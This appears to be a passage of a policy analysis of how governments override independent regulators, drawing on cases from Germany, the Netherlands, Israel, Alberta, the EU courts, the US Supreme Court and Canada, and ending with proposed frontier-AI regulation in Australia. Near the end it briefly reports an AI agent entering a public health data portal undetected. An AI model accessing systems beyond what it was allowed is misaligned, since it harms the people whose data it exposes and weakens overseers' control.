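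Politicians can also get round a prohibition without a ministerial authorisation. In July 2024 the cartel office prohibited Heidelberg University Hospital from taking a majority share in Mannheim's university hospital (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). That November, members of the state parliament asked their government about the timetable for applying to the federal minister for authorisation (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, 2024). By January 2025 a new exemption in the competition act let the hospital seek approval from the state's social affairs ministry instead (Gesundheitsindustrie BW, *Wichtiger Schritt in Richtung Klinikverbund Heidelberg-Mannheim*, 2025). The state, which owns the Heidelberg hospital, supported the plan. The merger began in January 2026 (Heidelberg University, *Merger of the Heidelberg and Mannheim University Hospitals Launched*, 2026), but a count of ministerial authorisations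 would not include it.

### The Netherlands and Norway

Dutch law similarly lets the minister license a prohibited merger if reasons of general interest outweigh the harm to competition. Nobody used this power for two decades. In September 2019 the competition authority refused to let PostNL, the national postal company, buy Sandd, its only large rival in delivering letters. Later that month Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, approved the purchase. She argued that as people sent fewer letters, a single network would keep the post affordable and protect jobs.

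A Rotterdam court annulled the licence in June 2020, within nine months of the decision, finding that Keijzer had not properly justified it. By then PostNL had closed Sandd's delivery network, so the first use of this long-unused power permanently eliminated a competitor despite the judgment. Keijzer stayed in office until September 2021, when the prime minister dismissed her for criticising the government's coronavirus policy.

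Ministers in Norway could once overrule the competition authority. Companies could appeal to the ministry against the authority's decisions, and the cabinet could allow a merger in cases of great importance to society. In 2016 parliament accepted the government's proposal to transfer appeals to an independent board and abolish the cabinet's power. The board began work in April 2017, and companies that lose there can go to court.

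The Norwegian government was willing to give up the power, which suggests that it cared more about avoiding blame than about rewarding supporters. But it may simply have wanted faster and more consistent appeals.

### Israel's exemption for offshore gas

Section 52 of Israel's competition law let the economy minister exempt a restrictive agreement for reasons of foreign policy or national security, after consulting a committee of parliament. Nobody had used it before 2015, when the government wanted to use it for Noble Energy of the United States and Delek of Israel, which controlled the country's two largest offshore gas fields, Tamar and Leviathan.

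The head of the competition authority, David Gilo, had concluded that their control of both fields harmed competition. He announced his resignation in May 2015, as the government prepared a deal that left much of that control in place. The economy minister, Aryeh Deri, would not sign the exemption. The government tried to transfer the power to the whole cabinet, but was not sure it could win the parliamentary vote this required. In November, Deri gave up the economy ministry but stayed in the cabinet, and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, took over the ministry. The parliamentary committee voted narrowly against the exemption, but its opinion was not binding, and Netanyahu signed in December.

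In March 2016 the High Court accepted the use of section 52 but struck down the government's promise in the deal not to change the rules for ten years. The majority held that a government could not bind its successors in this way. The government replaced that promise with a weaker one, and Leviathan began producing gas at the end of 2019, when Netanyahu was still prime minister.

The requirements in section 52 restrained the government less than Deri's refusal to sign. The grounds for using the power were narrow, but the government could plausibly describe almost any large energy project as a matter of national security. The duty to consult forced a public debate and delayed the deal without stopping it. But the law gave the power to one named minister, who would have had to defend the decision personally. The government needed about six months and a change of minister to overcome Deri's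 refusal.

### Alberta's section 67

These powers apply to one case at a time and take effect after the regulator has decided. Alberta's energy minister and environment minister can instead instruct the province's energy regulator in advance. Section 67 of the Responsible Energy Development Act of 2012 lets either minister give directions "when the Minister considers it to be appropriate". A direction can set priorities and guidelines, or ensure that the regulator's work is consistent with government policy, and the regulator must comply. The section itself does not require ministers to consult anyone, give reasons or inform the legislature.

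Bruno, in *Section 67 of the Responsible Energy Development Act*, explains that the regulator's predecessor was formally independent of ministers. When the legislature debated the new law, an opposition member warned that the part about government policy might encourage ministers to intervene too much. The government replied that it made policy and the regulator carried it out. Bruno concludes from this exchange that section 67 allows only general guidance that brings the regulator into line with policy. She notes that another Alberta statute protects the regulator's judgment in individual cases. She thinks the greatest danger is a direction on a policy question raised by an application already before the regulator, because the regulator must obey the minister and also treat the applicant and its opponents fairly.

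In 2020 Alberta's government cancelled a 1976 policy that restricted open-pit coal mining in the Rocky Mountains, then restored it the next year after protests. In March 2022 the energy minister, Sonya Savage, directed the regulator to stop approving new coal projects across much of the region, except "advanced" ones. The direction was general and publicly available, and it followed a public argument.

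A joint federal and provincial panel refused a coal mine at Grassy Mountain in 2021, and in 2023 the site's owner, Northback, applied to explore it again. To apply her exception, the regulator had to decide whether a mine it had helped to refuse could still be an advanced project. That November the new energy minister, Brian Jean, wrote to the regulator that the mine should count as one. His letter was not a formal direction, but the regulator accepted the applications in February 2024. That August a judge gave a nearby rural district permission to appeal. In January 2025 Jean lifted the restrictions altogether, and in May a panel of the regulator's commissioners approved the exploration.

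Alberta ministers had written such letters before. In a case Bruno describes, an energy minister wrote twice to the chairman of the province's utilities commission, asking him to pause or suspend its review of a power line. The commission approved the line, and a court found it arguable that the letters would make a reasonable person suspect bias. A list of formal directions would not include those letters or Jean's, although each concerned a single project more directly than Savage's order did.

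### Central banks

The laws of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom all let the government overrule the central bank on monetary policy, but no government has ever used this power.

| Country and date of the power | When the government may use it | What it must tell parliament | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1959 | When it disagrees with the bank's board and they cannot reach agreement | The order, the government's reasons and the board's own statement, within 15 sitting days | No fixed limit |
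| Canada, 1967 | After consulting the governor, with the cabinet's approval | A written directive in specific terms, which it must also publish at once | The period stated in the directive |
| United Kingdom, 1998 | When the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it | An order, which lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it | Three months at most |

Canada wrote its law after a damaging dispute in 1961, when the government wanted lower interest rates than the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, would accept. The law at the time did not say who should prevail, so ministers tried to remove him by an act of parliament. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job only after stating publicly that the government had the right to direct the bank, and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry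 out a directive should resign. Parliament put the power to issue directives into law in 1967. A finance minister who used it today would have to publish a specific instruction, and the governor would probably resign.

In 2023 an independent review recommended that Australia's parliament repeal the treasurer's power to overrule the Reserve Bank. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, agreed and introduced a bill. A former treasurer, Peter Costello, and two former governors of the bank objected that an elected government should have the last word in an emergency. In September 2024, while the bill was still before parliament, the Greens demanded that Chalmers use the power to cut interest rates, and he refused. Parliament passed the bill's other reforms that November but kept the power.

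Like the Norwegian government, Chalmers was at first willing to give up the power. One reason, as the Greens' demand shows, was that having the power made him answerable for interest rates even when he didn't use it.

### Why a count of zero is ambiguous

A minister may leave a power unused because using it would lose too many votes or upset investors. But the regulator may also have given way in advance, leaving the minister nothing to overrule. Both situations produce the same record of an unused power.

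Suppose the Mines Authority must set a limit on the copper that Eskmoor may release into the river. It wants 2 micrograms per litre, and the minister wants 10. The minister can override the authority, but doing so would be politically damaging. Let c be the largest gap between the authority's limit and 10 that the minister would tolerate to avoid that damage. The minister overrides any limit below 10 − c.

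If c is 9, the authority can set its preferred limit of 2, because the gap is only 8. If c is 3, the minister would override a limit of 2, so an authority that foresees this sets the limit at 7. The minister never uses the power in either case. It has no effect on the river in the first case, but in the second it more than triples the copper that Eskmoor may release.

In this model, overrides happen only when the authority misjudges the minister. In Germany, companies made 14 applications for ministerial authorisation in the first 17 years and only eight in the next 28. The decline may mean that ministers became harder to persuade, or that companies learned what ministers would accept and stopped proposing hopeless mergers. A regulator can also choose to be overruled, since being openly overruled may protect its reputation better than quietly giving in. Bruno notes that agencies may instead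 ask a minister for guidance in hard cases, to reduce the risk of appeals or escape criticism for an unpopular decision.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether ministers are deterred from overruling a regulator or the regulator is giving way in advance. The simplest is a regulator openly defying the government. In November 2007 Australia's central bank raised interest rates less than three weeks before a federal election. The government, which had campaigned on keeping rates low, had the legal power to overrule the bank but did not use it, and lost the election. A bank that gave way in advance would surely have waited a month, so this case is strong evidence that the minister was deterred. The German cartel office's 200 or so prohibitions are also reassuring, although we can't tell from them whether it let some borderline mergers through. Budzinski and Stöhr point out that the office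 is still within the economy ministry's remit, which may weaken its independence in practice.

Researchers can also check whether a regulator's decisions change when politicians' preferences change but the law does not. The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran did this for the US Federal Trade Commission in 1983. Congress rarely intervened openly in the commission's work, yet the kinds of case it brought followed the views of the senators who oversaw it. Weingast and Moran concluded that Congress controlled the commission without needing to use its powers. Terry Moe replied that they had neglected other influences, including the president and the commission's own leaders. It would also be hard to separate the minister's influence from the chair's at the Mines Authority, because a new minister may also appoint a new chair.

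Comparing a regulator's decisions before and after a change in the override power would give better evidence. If Norway's competition authority had been holding back because it feared the cabinet would overrule it, it should have stopped more mergers, or imposed stricter conditions, after the override changed in 2017. The comparison would be rough, because the authority intervenes in only a few mergers a year and the economy changes too.

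The most direct evidence of informal pressure is in a regulator's files. Drafts and call records would show, for example, if engineers recommended a limit of 2 and the board raised it to 7 after the ministry telephoned. Such evidence exists for Canada's telecommunications commission, which reopened its ruling on internet billing in 2011 after a minister threatened to overturn the ruling, and for Alberta's energy regulator, which accepted Northback's applications after Jean's letter. Neither case would appear in a count of formal powers used. In the Alberta case, the letter alone does not prove that the regulator would otherwise have refused the applications.

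So the central banks' record probably reflects ministers' restraint more than the banks' obedience, at least in Australia. Ministers may not show a new regulator the same restraint. A central bank has a single published target, and financial markets react badly to interference within hours. A regulator that weighs copper against jobs has neither protection, so it can move its limit from 2 to 7 and give a respectable reason.

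### How to make an override costly

In the copper example, each increase of 1 in c, the political damage an override does to the minister, lets the authority move its limit 1 microgram closer to the one it prefers, even if the minister never overrides it. The conditions attached to an override therefore matter more than how often ministers have used it. The laws described here contain six conditions that increase this damage, though each has a weakness.

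*Narrow grounds* make it harder to justify an override for ordinary political reasons. Britain's requirement of extreme economic circumstances works well because people could quickly disprove a false claim using economic figures. By contrast, German ministers can add new kinds of public interest as cases arise, and Alberta's ministers need only think a direction appropriate. Israel's experience shows that even a narrow phrase is a weak limit if ministers can stretch its meaning. The law should name facts that an outsider can check, such as a shortage of supply, rather than national security in general.

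Written reasons let opponents test the minister's case. They are most useful if the minister has to answer each of the regulator's findings and the law forbids the minister to redo the technical work. Under the German arrangement, the minister for Eskmoor could say that jobs justify more copper in the river, but could not claim that the copper is harmless. This would make the disagreement about values public. A duty to give reasons will not stop a minister who is willing to defend an unpopular decision, as Altmaier's approval in 2019 suggests.

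Publishing the regulator's view before the minister decides prevents the minister from negotiating changes to the advice before anyone else has seen it. In Germany, the cartel office's prohibition and the commission's opinion are both public before the minister decides, and four companies withdrew after the commission advised against them. Under Australia's central bank law, parliament receives the board's statement only after the government has overruled the board, so the statement informs public debate but comes too late to influence the decision.

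*Tabling in parliament* means the minister must present the decision to members, who can then question it. How much this constrains the minister depends on whether members can do more than ask questions. Britain's order lapses unless both houses approve it, whereas Netanyahu could ignore the committee that voted against him. Where the cabinet controls parliament, ministers may easily win even a binding vote, but they still have to ask their own members to support them in public.

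*Time limits* can apply to the minister's decision or to its effects. Germany's six-month limit stops ministers from keeping an application open while they bargain over it, and because silence counts as refusal, they cannot approve a merger by doing nothing. Britain's three-month limit suits interest rates because the bank can change them back, but it would be useless for irreversible decisions such as a merger or a mine. For those, the law should delay the override's effect until a court has heard any challenge, so that Eskmoor, for example, could not start digging before then. A similar delay might have kept Sandd's network open until the Rotterdam court ruled.

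*Court review* makes the other conditions enforceable, provided that the right people can sue. Commercial rivals had the money and motive to bring the cases against E.ON and Edeka, but they were also willing to drop them in return for concessions. E.ON settled with its opponents and Rewe withdrew in exchange for supermarkets, so no court finally decided whether either authorisation was lawful. Consumers, who would pay more if competition weakened, had no part in these deals. An enabling law could let the regulator, or a public body with no commercial interest, continue a case after the original challenger withdraws. Judges would still have to decide how far to defer to a minister's view of the public interest.

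Making it harder to override a regulator may lead ministers to use methods the law does not cover. Jean wrote a letter, and German politicians created an exemption that let the Heidelberg hospital avoid a ministerial authorisation. Strongly protected regulators also attract more party appointments. A law that sets strict conditions on overrides should therefore require the regulator to publish all communications from a minister about a pending case, and forbid it to give them any weight unless they are lawful directions.

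## What courts have said about ministers' powers over regulators

Legal limits on overrides, directions and dismissals protect a regulator only if courts enforce them and no higher law makes them invalid. The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled against governments that kept powers over energy and data protection regulators, but the US Supreme Court has struck down a law that protected regulators from the president. In Canada, as in other Westminster systems, courts mostly enforce whatever the statute provides, so a regulator's independence can depend on a few words about how its head holds office.

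### Exclusive competence in EU energy law

Under the EU's 2009 energy directives, each member state's regulator must itself set or approve the charges for using electricity and gas networks, or at least the method for calculating them. Germany let its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), decide what each network company could charge, but section 24 of the country's energy law let the federal government prescribe the method.

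A government that controls the method an agency must use also controls much of the result. Suppose a network company has invested €1 billion of its shareholders' money in power lines. If the government's method allows a return of 6 per cent instead of 5, customers pay an extra €10 million a year. An agency that has to apply that method is in the same position as the Mines Authority, which had to judge Eskmoor's dam by a code that the minister controlled.

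The European Commission decided in 2018 to take Germany to the Court of Justice because the German energy regulator did not have "full discretion" over network charges, according to DW's *EU refers Germany to court over energy laws* (2018). The court ruled for the Commission in September 2021, in case C-718/18. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* explains that, under the judgment, a national government may neither set the method for calculating these charges nor approve it. National parliaments may not restrict the regulator's exclusive tasks either, so Germany could not comply by putting the same method in a statute. In 2009 the court had similarly ruled against the German law behind Deutsche Telekom's broadband exemption, holding that the regulator, not the legislature, had to judge whether a new telecommunications market needed regulating.

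Belgium lost a similar case, C-767/19, in December 2020. Its law let the energy regulator propose certain measures to protect competition but left the decision to the government, which also set the conditions for connecting to the networks. The court held that the directives required Belgium to give the regulator alone the power to make these decisions.

Governments can still make energy policy under the directives, which allow them to issue "general policy guidelines" that do not concern the regulator's own tasks. Advocate General Pitruzzella (2021) advised the court before it ruled in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany*. Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules* reports his view that member states may issue such guidelines and choose how to organise their regulator, but that section 24 intruded on the agency's exclusive competence. In a Slovak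 case in 2020, the court also ruled that ministries may take part in a regulator's price proceedings, as long as their opinions do not bind the regulator. The table shows what these rules mean for a government.

| Subject | What the government may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Energy policy | Set targets for renewable power, pay subsidies, levy taxes | Turn these aims into instructions on network charges |
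| Network charges | Give the regulator its opinion | Set the charges or the method, or insist on approving them |
| Connection to networks | Comment on the regulator's proposals | Set the conditions itself |
| The regulator's leaders | Appoint them for a fixed term | Dismiss them because it dislikes their decisions |

The government could announce that it wanted more wind farms and pay people to build them, but it could not order the regulator to connect them at half price. This rule is stricter than the usual distinction between general and specific directions, because even a published instruction that applied to every company would be unlawful if it concerned one of the listed tasks.

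The OECD found that officials in the Western Balkans and on the EU's eastern borders often wrongly believed that EU law required regulators to answer only to parliament. EU law also does not protect every regulator. The rule on network charges comes from particular directives and would not stop a member state from reserving the decision on the Eskmoor mine for a minister.

### The threat of interference

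The court's thinking about independence comes largely from EU data protection law, which required supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence". In Germany, the governments of the federal states supervised the authorities that monitored private companies' use of personal data, and could influence or even replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies they monitored, and that this supervision merely ensured they followed the law.

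The court disagreed in March 2010, in case C-518/07. It held that the mere risk of political influence was enough, regardless of how often the state governments had intervened, because an authority that knew its supervisor's views might follow them in advance. The court called this "prior compliance". It also observed that a state government might have interests of its own, such as using the data for tax collection or favouring a company important to the local economy.

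The court removed the power altogether, so it did not have to work out whether ministers were holding back or regulators were simply complying. No one had to prove that supervision had changed any of the German authorities' decisions. This approach protects regulators that would otherwise give way quietly, but it also removes powers that ministers might never have misused.

In C-288/12, the court applied the same reasoning to a dismissal in Hungary. András Jóri became the country's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Under a new constitution, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and appointed somebody else to lead it, almost three years before his term was due to end. The government said it had reorganised the institution and had not dismissed anyone.

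In April 2014 the court ruled that Hungary could restructure its authority but had to respect the term of the commissioner, Jóri. Otherwise any government could remove an awkward regulator by renaming the office, and fear of this would encourage regulators to comply in advance. The judgment therefore protects regulators in a way that a clause on dismissal alone would not. But it came only a few months before Jóri's term would have expired, and it did not return him to office.

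### Germany's argument from democracy

Germany made a constitutional argument for keeping its power over network charges. Its Basic Law says that all state authority comes from the people. German lawyers traditionally take this to require an unbroken chain from voters through parliament and ministers to officials. On this view, an agency that chose its own method for setting charges would be making policy without a sufficient democratic mandate. The federal government's ordinances supplied that mandate because the government answered to parliament.

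The court replied that democracy does not require every public authority to be subordinate to a minister. It had said the same in the 2010 data protection case, where it listed other ways to hold an authority to account. Parliament or the government can appoint its leaders, parliament can define its powers and require reports, and courts can review its decisions. In the energy case, the court added that the agency's mandate came from EU law. According to White & Case, it found the directives and the more detailed EU rules on networks specific enough to guide the agency, and noted that they had passed through the European legislative procedure. National regulators therefore had to make technical rather than political judgments.

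The reply is convincing about accountability but less so about the nature of the decisions. EU law requires network charges to reflect costs and not to discriminate, but many ways of dividing the costs would meet those requirements. In northern Germany, for example, customers used to pay more for the grid because many wind farms needed connections. Since 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur has spread much of the extra cost across the whole country, which helps some households at the expense of others. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, this is the kind of decision a politician would most want to keep. The directives leave the choice with an agency partly to stop politicians from using it to win votes.

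Critics in Germany feared that the agency would become too powerful. Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence German network regulator* quotes the law firm Becker Büttner Held's warning of a "super-agency" that would make its own law and then apply it. The firm had an interest in the dispute because it advises energy companies, some of which had objected to the agency's plans to lower their revenue from network fees. But customers also have reason to object, because a company or household that dislikes the agency's method can no longer ask the Bundestag to change it.

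The judgment did not itself transfer the powers. On the day of the ruling, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) said it would have to change the way it worked and promised to limit the legal uncertainty. The German parliament gave it the necessary powers at the end of 2023, and the government's old ordinances are expiring in stages.

### The US Supreme Court and the Federal Trade Commission

American law on dismissing regulators long rested on a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The FTC's statute lets the president dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without alleging any of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

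In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It accepted that the president could dismiss purely executive officials, but held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power because the agency acted as an aid partly to Congress and partly to the courts. Courts at first applied this ruling broadly to multi-member boards, then narrowed it in later cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

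President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

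Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion begins with the constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The president needs officials to help carry out the laws. They use the president's power, not their own, and he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support for this in a 1789 decision of the first Congress and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 ruling that let the president dismiss a postmaster.

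Roberts then considered the FTC's powers. It writes rules that have the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court, where it can win penalties worth billions of dollars. The opinion classes all three powers as executive, so the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. It overrules anything left of the 1935 ruling, Humphrey's, beyond the observation that a body with no executive power need not be under the president's control.

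The opinion treats democratic accountability, one explanation for why ministers keep decisions, as a constitutional requirement. Roberts argued that voters should know whom to blame and dismiss when officials use power badly. He added that agencies insulated from the president are still exposed to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. Weingast and Moran's study of the FTC gives this some support, although Moe's criticism of that study applies here too.

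### The dissent and Gorsuch's warning

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the constitution does not mention dismissal and so leaves the question to Congress and the president, who have created agencies like the FTC for about 140 years. She pointed out that the 1935 case concerned the same clause of the same statute. She also noted that Roberts had suggested a remedy as recently as 2020, when the court struck down similar protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. He had said Congress could solve the problem by giving that agency several members, like the FTC.

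Slaughter proposed that courts accept any reasonable limit on dismissal. Roberts replied that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency and much of the Justice Department out of the president's control. That is a fair objection to her test, but it does not explain why the court could not have kept the older, narrower exception for boards of experts. The court rejected that exception on the ground that nobody had been able to say clearly which boards it covered.

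Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed that presidents would not control them. The agencies have now lost their protection from presidential control but kept those powers. Congress granted the powers by simple majority, but the president can veto a bill to take them back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House, which might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution prompted by a third. He wants the court to limit how much power Congress may delegate to any agency.

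His argument fits the policy-conflict theory, in which a legislature delegates less when it distrusts whoever controls the agency. Some of the FTC's designers would apparently have preferred no commission to one the president controlled.

### What Congress can still protect

Under *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect the leaders of a federal regulator from dismissal if the regulator makes binding rules, judges cases or takes companies to court. Congress can still give them fixed terms and require the Senate to confirm them, but a seven-year term is now only the longest a member may serve before reappointment. Limits on how many members may come from one party are also weaker, since a president can dismiss the other members and leave their seats empty. After the dismissals, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's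 Executor* (2026), the dissent considers protection in doubt at agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

The court decided who may dismiss commissioners but did not decide whether the president may take their decisions for them. The difference may matter little in practice, because a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can use that power to direct them without publishing anything. If the Mines Authority were a federal American agency, the president could tell its chair to approve Eskmoor's pit and dismiss her if she refused, though the authority would still have to give reasons that a court would accept.

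Custom, as well as law, can make regulators independent. Gorsuch observed that the statute governing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, does not explicitly protect its members from dismissal. Presidents had generally treated them as protected anyway. That custom will be harder to maintain now that the court has rejected the principle behind it.

The ruling leaves more room for a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may just assist Congress. The Chemical Safety Board, which is also on the dissent's list, could test this distinction. It investigates industrial accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or shut a plant. Congress could probably protect the members of an advisory body that reported to Congress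 and had no power over firms. But such a body would not be a regulator in the OECD's sense, and any action on its advice would have to come from someone the president can dismiss. The opinion also left open the position of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

The ruling does not cover state agencies, because it concerns the president's power under the federal constitution. Each state's own constitution determines whether its governor may dismiss a regulator, and many states divide executive power by electing an attorney general separately from the governor. A state could create an independent regulator for mines, or for frontier AI, if its constitution allowed it. The regulator's main weakness would be that Congress can often override state law.

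### The Federal Reserve

The court treated the central bank differently on the same day. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denies them. In *Trump v. Cook* the court ruled five to four that she could stay because the president had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026).

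Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settles. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads it as holding that the protection is constitutional, while the National Law Review says the court has not definitively settled the question. The first reading seems stronger, because a right to notice and a hearing would mean little if the president could dismiss governors without cause. But the case reached the court at an interim stage, and the majority did not fully define "cause". Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* concludes that Trump could try again.

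In *Slaughter*, Roberts based the possible exception for the Federal Reserve on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. He described the Federal Reserve as a possible exception only "to the extent" that it follows this tradition. That qualification could cause difficulty, because the Federal Reserve also writes rules for banks and penalises those that break them, which looks much like the FTC's work.

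A new regulator could not easily claim the same exception, because it would have to show a comparable history. Showing that its work was technical or that investors needed a reliable promise would not be enough. The credible-commitment theory would justify protecting a pipeline regulator for much the same reasons as a central bank, but the argument from history does not extend to the pipeline regulator.

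### Canada's nuclear regulator and the words on tenure

Canada has neither an equivalent of the EU directives nor a constitutional rule that the executive must be able to dismiss regulators. Parliament can protect a regulator as strongly as it likes and remove the protection later. A 2007 dispute about a nuclear reactor shows how quickly Parliament can act and how closely courts read its statutes.

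The reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, made isotopes that hospitals around the world used to diagnose and treat patients. It belonged to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the federal government. Its licence required AECL to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, staff discovered that AECL had not done so. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission would not let the reactor restart until AECL either made the connections or applied to change the licence and showed at a hearing that the reactor could run safely without them. The Commission offered to speed up the hearing.

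When isotopes ran short, the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked the commission's president, Linda Keen, on 8 December to hold a hearing immediately. She replied that she was still waiting for AECL's application. Two days later the cabinet prepared a directive for the commission to consider the health of patients who depended on isotopes. The law allowed only general directives on broad policy. This one was worded generally, but the government plainly had one reactor in mind.

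The directive reached Keen at 11 a.m. on 11 December. That afternoon the government introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days regardless of its licence conditions. All parties supported the bill, and it became law the next day. Parliament had openly overruled the regulator. The decision involved values as well as engineering, because Parliament had to weigh certain harm to patients against a small risk of an accident. No Canadian court could have blocked the law merely because the commission was supposed to be independent.

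In a letter of 27 December, Lunn then questioned Keen's judgment and complained that the commission had not changed its approach after the directive, although it had received the directive only hours before the bill. Keen replied in detail on 8 January 2008 and asked for an independent review. On 15 January the cabinet ended her appointment as president but kept her as an ordinary member on about the same salary. World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator* quotes the government's explanation that she had not shown the leadership it expected in a growing health crisis. Keen went to court and resigned as a member that September.

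The Federal Court of Canada's decision in *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) depended on a gap in the statute. Members of the commission held office "during good behaviour", so the cabinet could remove them only for cause. The cabinet chose the president from among the members, but the statute did not specify the terms on which the president held that position. Under Canada's general interpretation rules, someone in public office serves "at pleasure" unless the law or the terms of appointment provide otherwise. Keen's original appointment document also stated that she was president "during Our Pleasure".

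Keen's lawyers argued that the two roles were too closely connected to have different protection, and that Canada's international obligations on nuclear safety required an independent regulator. Justice Roger Hughes rejected both arguments, relying on an earlier case in which the vice-chairman of an immigration board had lost that position but stayed on as a member. Because Keen served as president at pleasure, the government owed her only notice and a chance to respond, and it had given her both.

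The judge also wrote that if Keen had held the presidency during good behaviour, the government's treatment of her would have shown "a clear lack of fairness". Lunn had not given adequate grounds, and Keen's letter had answered any suggestion of bad behaviour. The same facts would therefore have produced the opposite result if parliament had applied the phrase "during good behaviour" to the president, as it already had to members.

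The commission's president ran its staff and assigned members to hearings, so protecting her vote as a member did not fully protect her influence. An enabling law should therefore state the tenure of every position that carries separate powers, including the chair and the chief executive. It should also define cause for removal and say who decides whether it exists. These provisions would not have prevented the law that restarted the reactor, but they would have made it harder to punish the regulator afterwards.

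### Silence, and dictation without a legal power

In *Ocean Port Hotel*, a 2001 case that the Federal Court of Canada quoted at length, the Supreme Court of Canada said that when a statute is silent or ambiguous, judges should generally assume the legislature wanted the tribunal to be fair and independent. But clear words override this assumption, because most tribunals exist to carry out government policy and the legislature decides how close to ministers they should be. The case concerned a liquor appeal board whose members the government could dismiss at will, and the court upheld that arrangement.

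In a 2006 case about a dismissed arbitrator of tenancy disputes, a British Columbia judge thought this went too far for tribunals that do work taken from the courts. He objected that a government could give a judge's job to a "cowed or needy sycophant" simply by moving it to a tribunal. His objection is strongest for bodies that settle disputes between private parties. It would help the Mines Authority less, because courts did not previously license mines.

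The law gives a regulator more protection when a minister interferes without statutory power to do so. In 1946 Quebec's premier, Maurice Duplessis, told the head of the province's liquor commission to cancel the licence of Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner who had posted bail for hundreds of Jehovah's Witnesses. The law gave that decision to the commission, not the premier, and in 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay Roncarelli more than $33,000 in damages. So even without a higher law like the EU's, a minister may not dictate a decision that statute gives only to the regulator. But Roncarelli waited 12 years for the damages, which did not save his restaurant, and a later legislature could have given the premier the power he lacked.

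## Who decides under current and proposed AI laws

Courts can stop ministers from taking over a regulator's decisions only if a law gives the regulator those decisions. Few laws on frontier AI do this. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, a company generally decides for itself when to release a new model. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, but the Commission is the EU's political executive as well as its regulator of frontier models.

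Most of these governments began by testing models, which requires experts and the developers' cooperation but no legislation. Their testers work inside ministries and have no power over firms. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday, and on Friday government testers find that almost anyone can get it to attack a hospital's computers. The testers can tell the company and the minister. Countries differ on whether anyone can then stop the release, and on whether a minister can tell that person what to do.

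### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia did not at first plan a separate regulator for frontier AI. It set up an AI Safety Institute, which ministers Ayres and Charlton announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute would evaluate new capabilities, share information and support action on risks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators would deal with harms in their own fields, and the institute would advise them and ministers.

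In July 2026 the government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on its existing expectations of data centres (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). The early detail was mostly about matters such as the energy and water that data centres use, the protection of workers and creators, and consumer priorities including privacy and a digital duty of care (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). In August parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

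Then a security breach made frontier AI a political issue. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an old data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. On 10 November ministers proposed a regulator for AI safety. iTnews reports that developers would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development and deployment, allow independent evaluation and quickly disclose rogue behaviour. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that did not comply.

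Australian ministers have promised a regulator, but they would not be giving up a power they already had, since Australia has no system of penalties for unsafe frontier models. They also plan to keep the testing. The AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Both facts count against reading the promise as blame shifting, though it may look that way because it came within weeks of an embarrassing disclosure.

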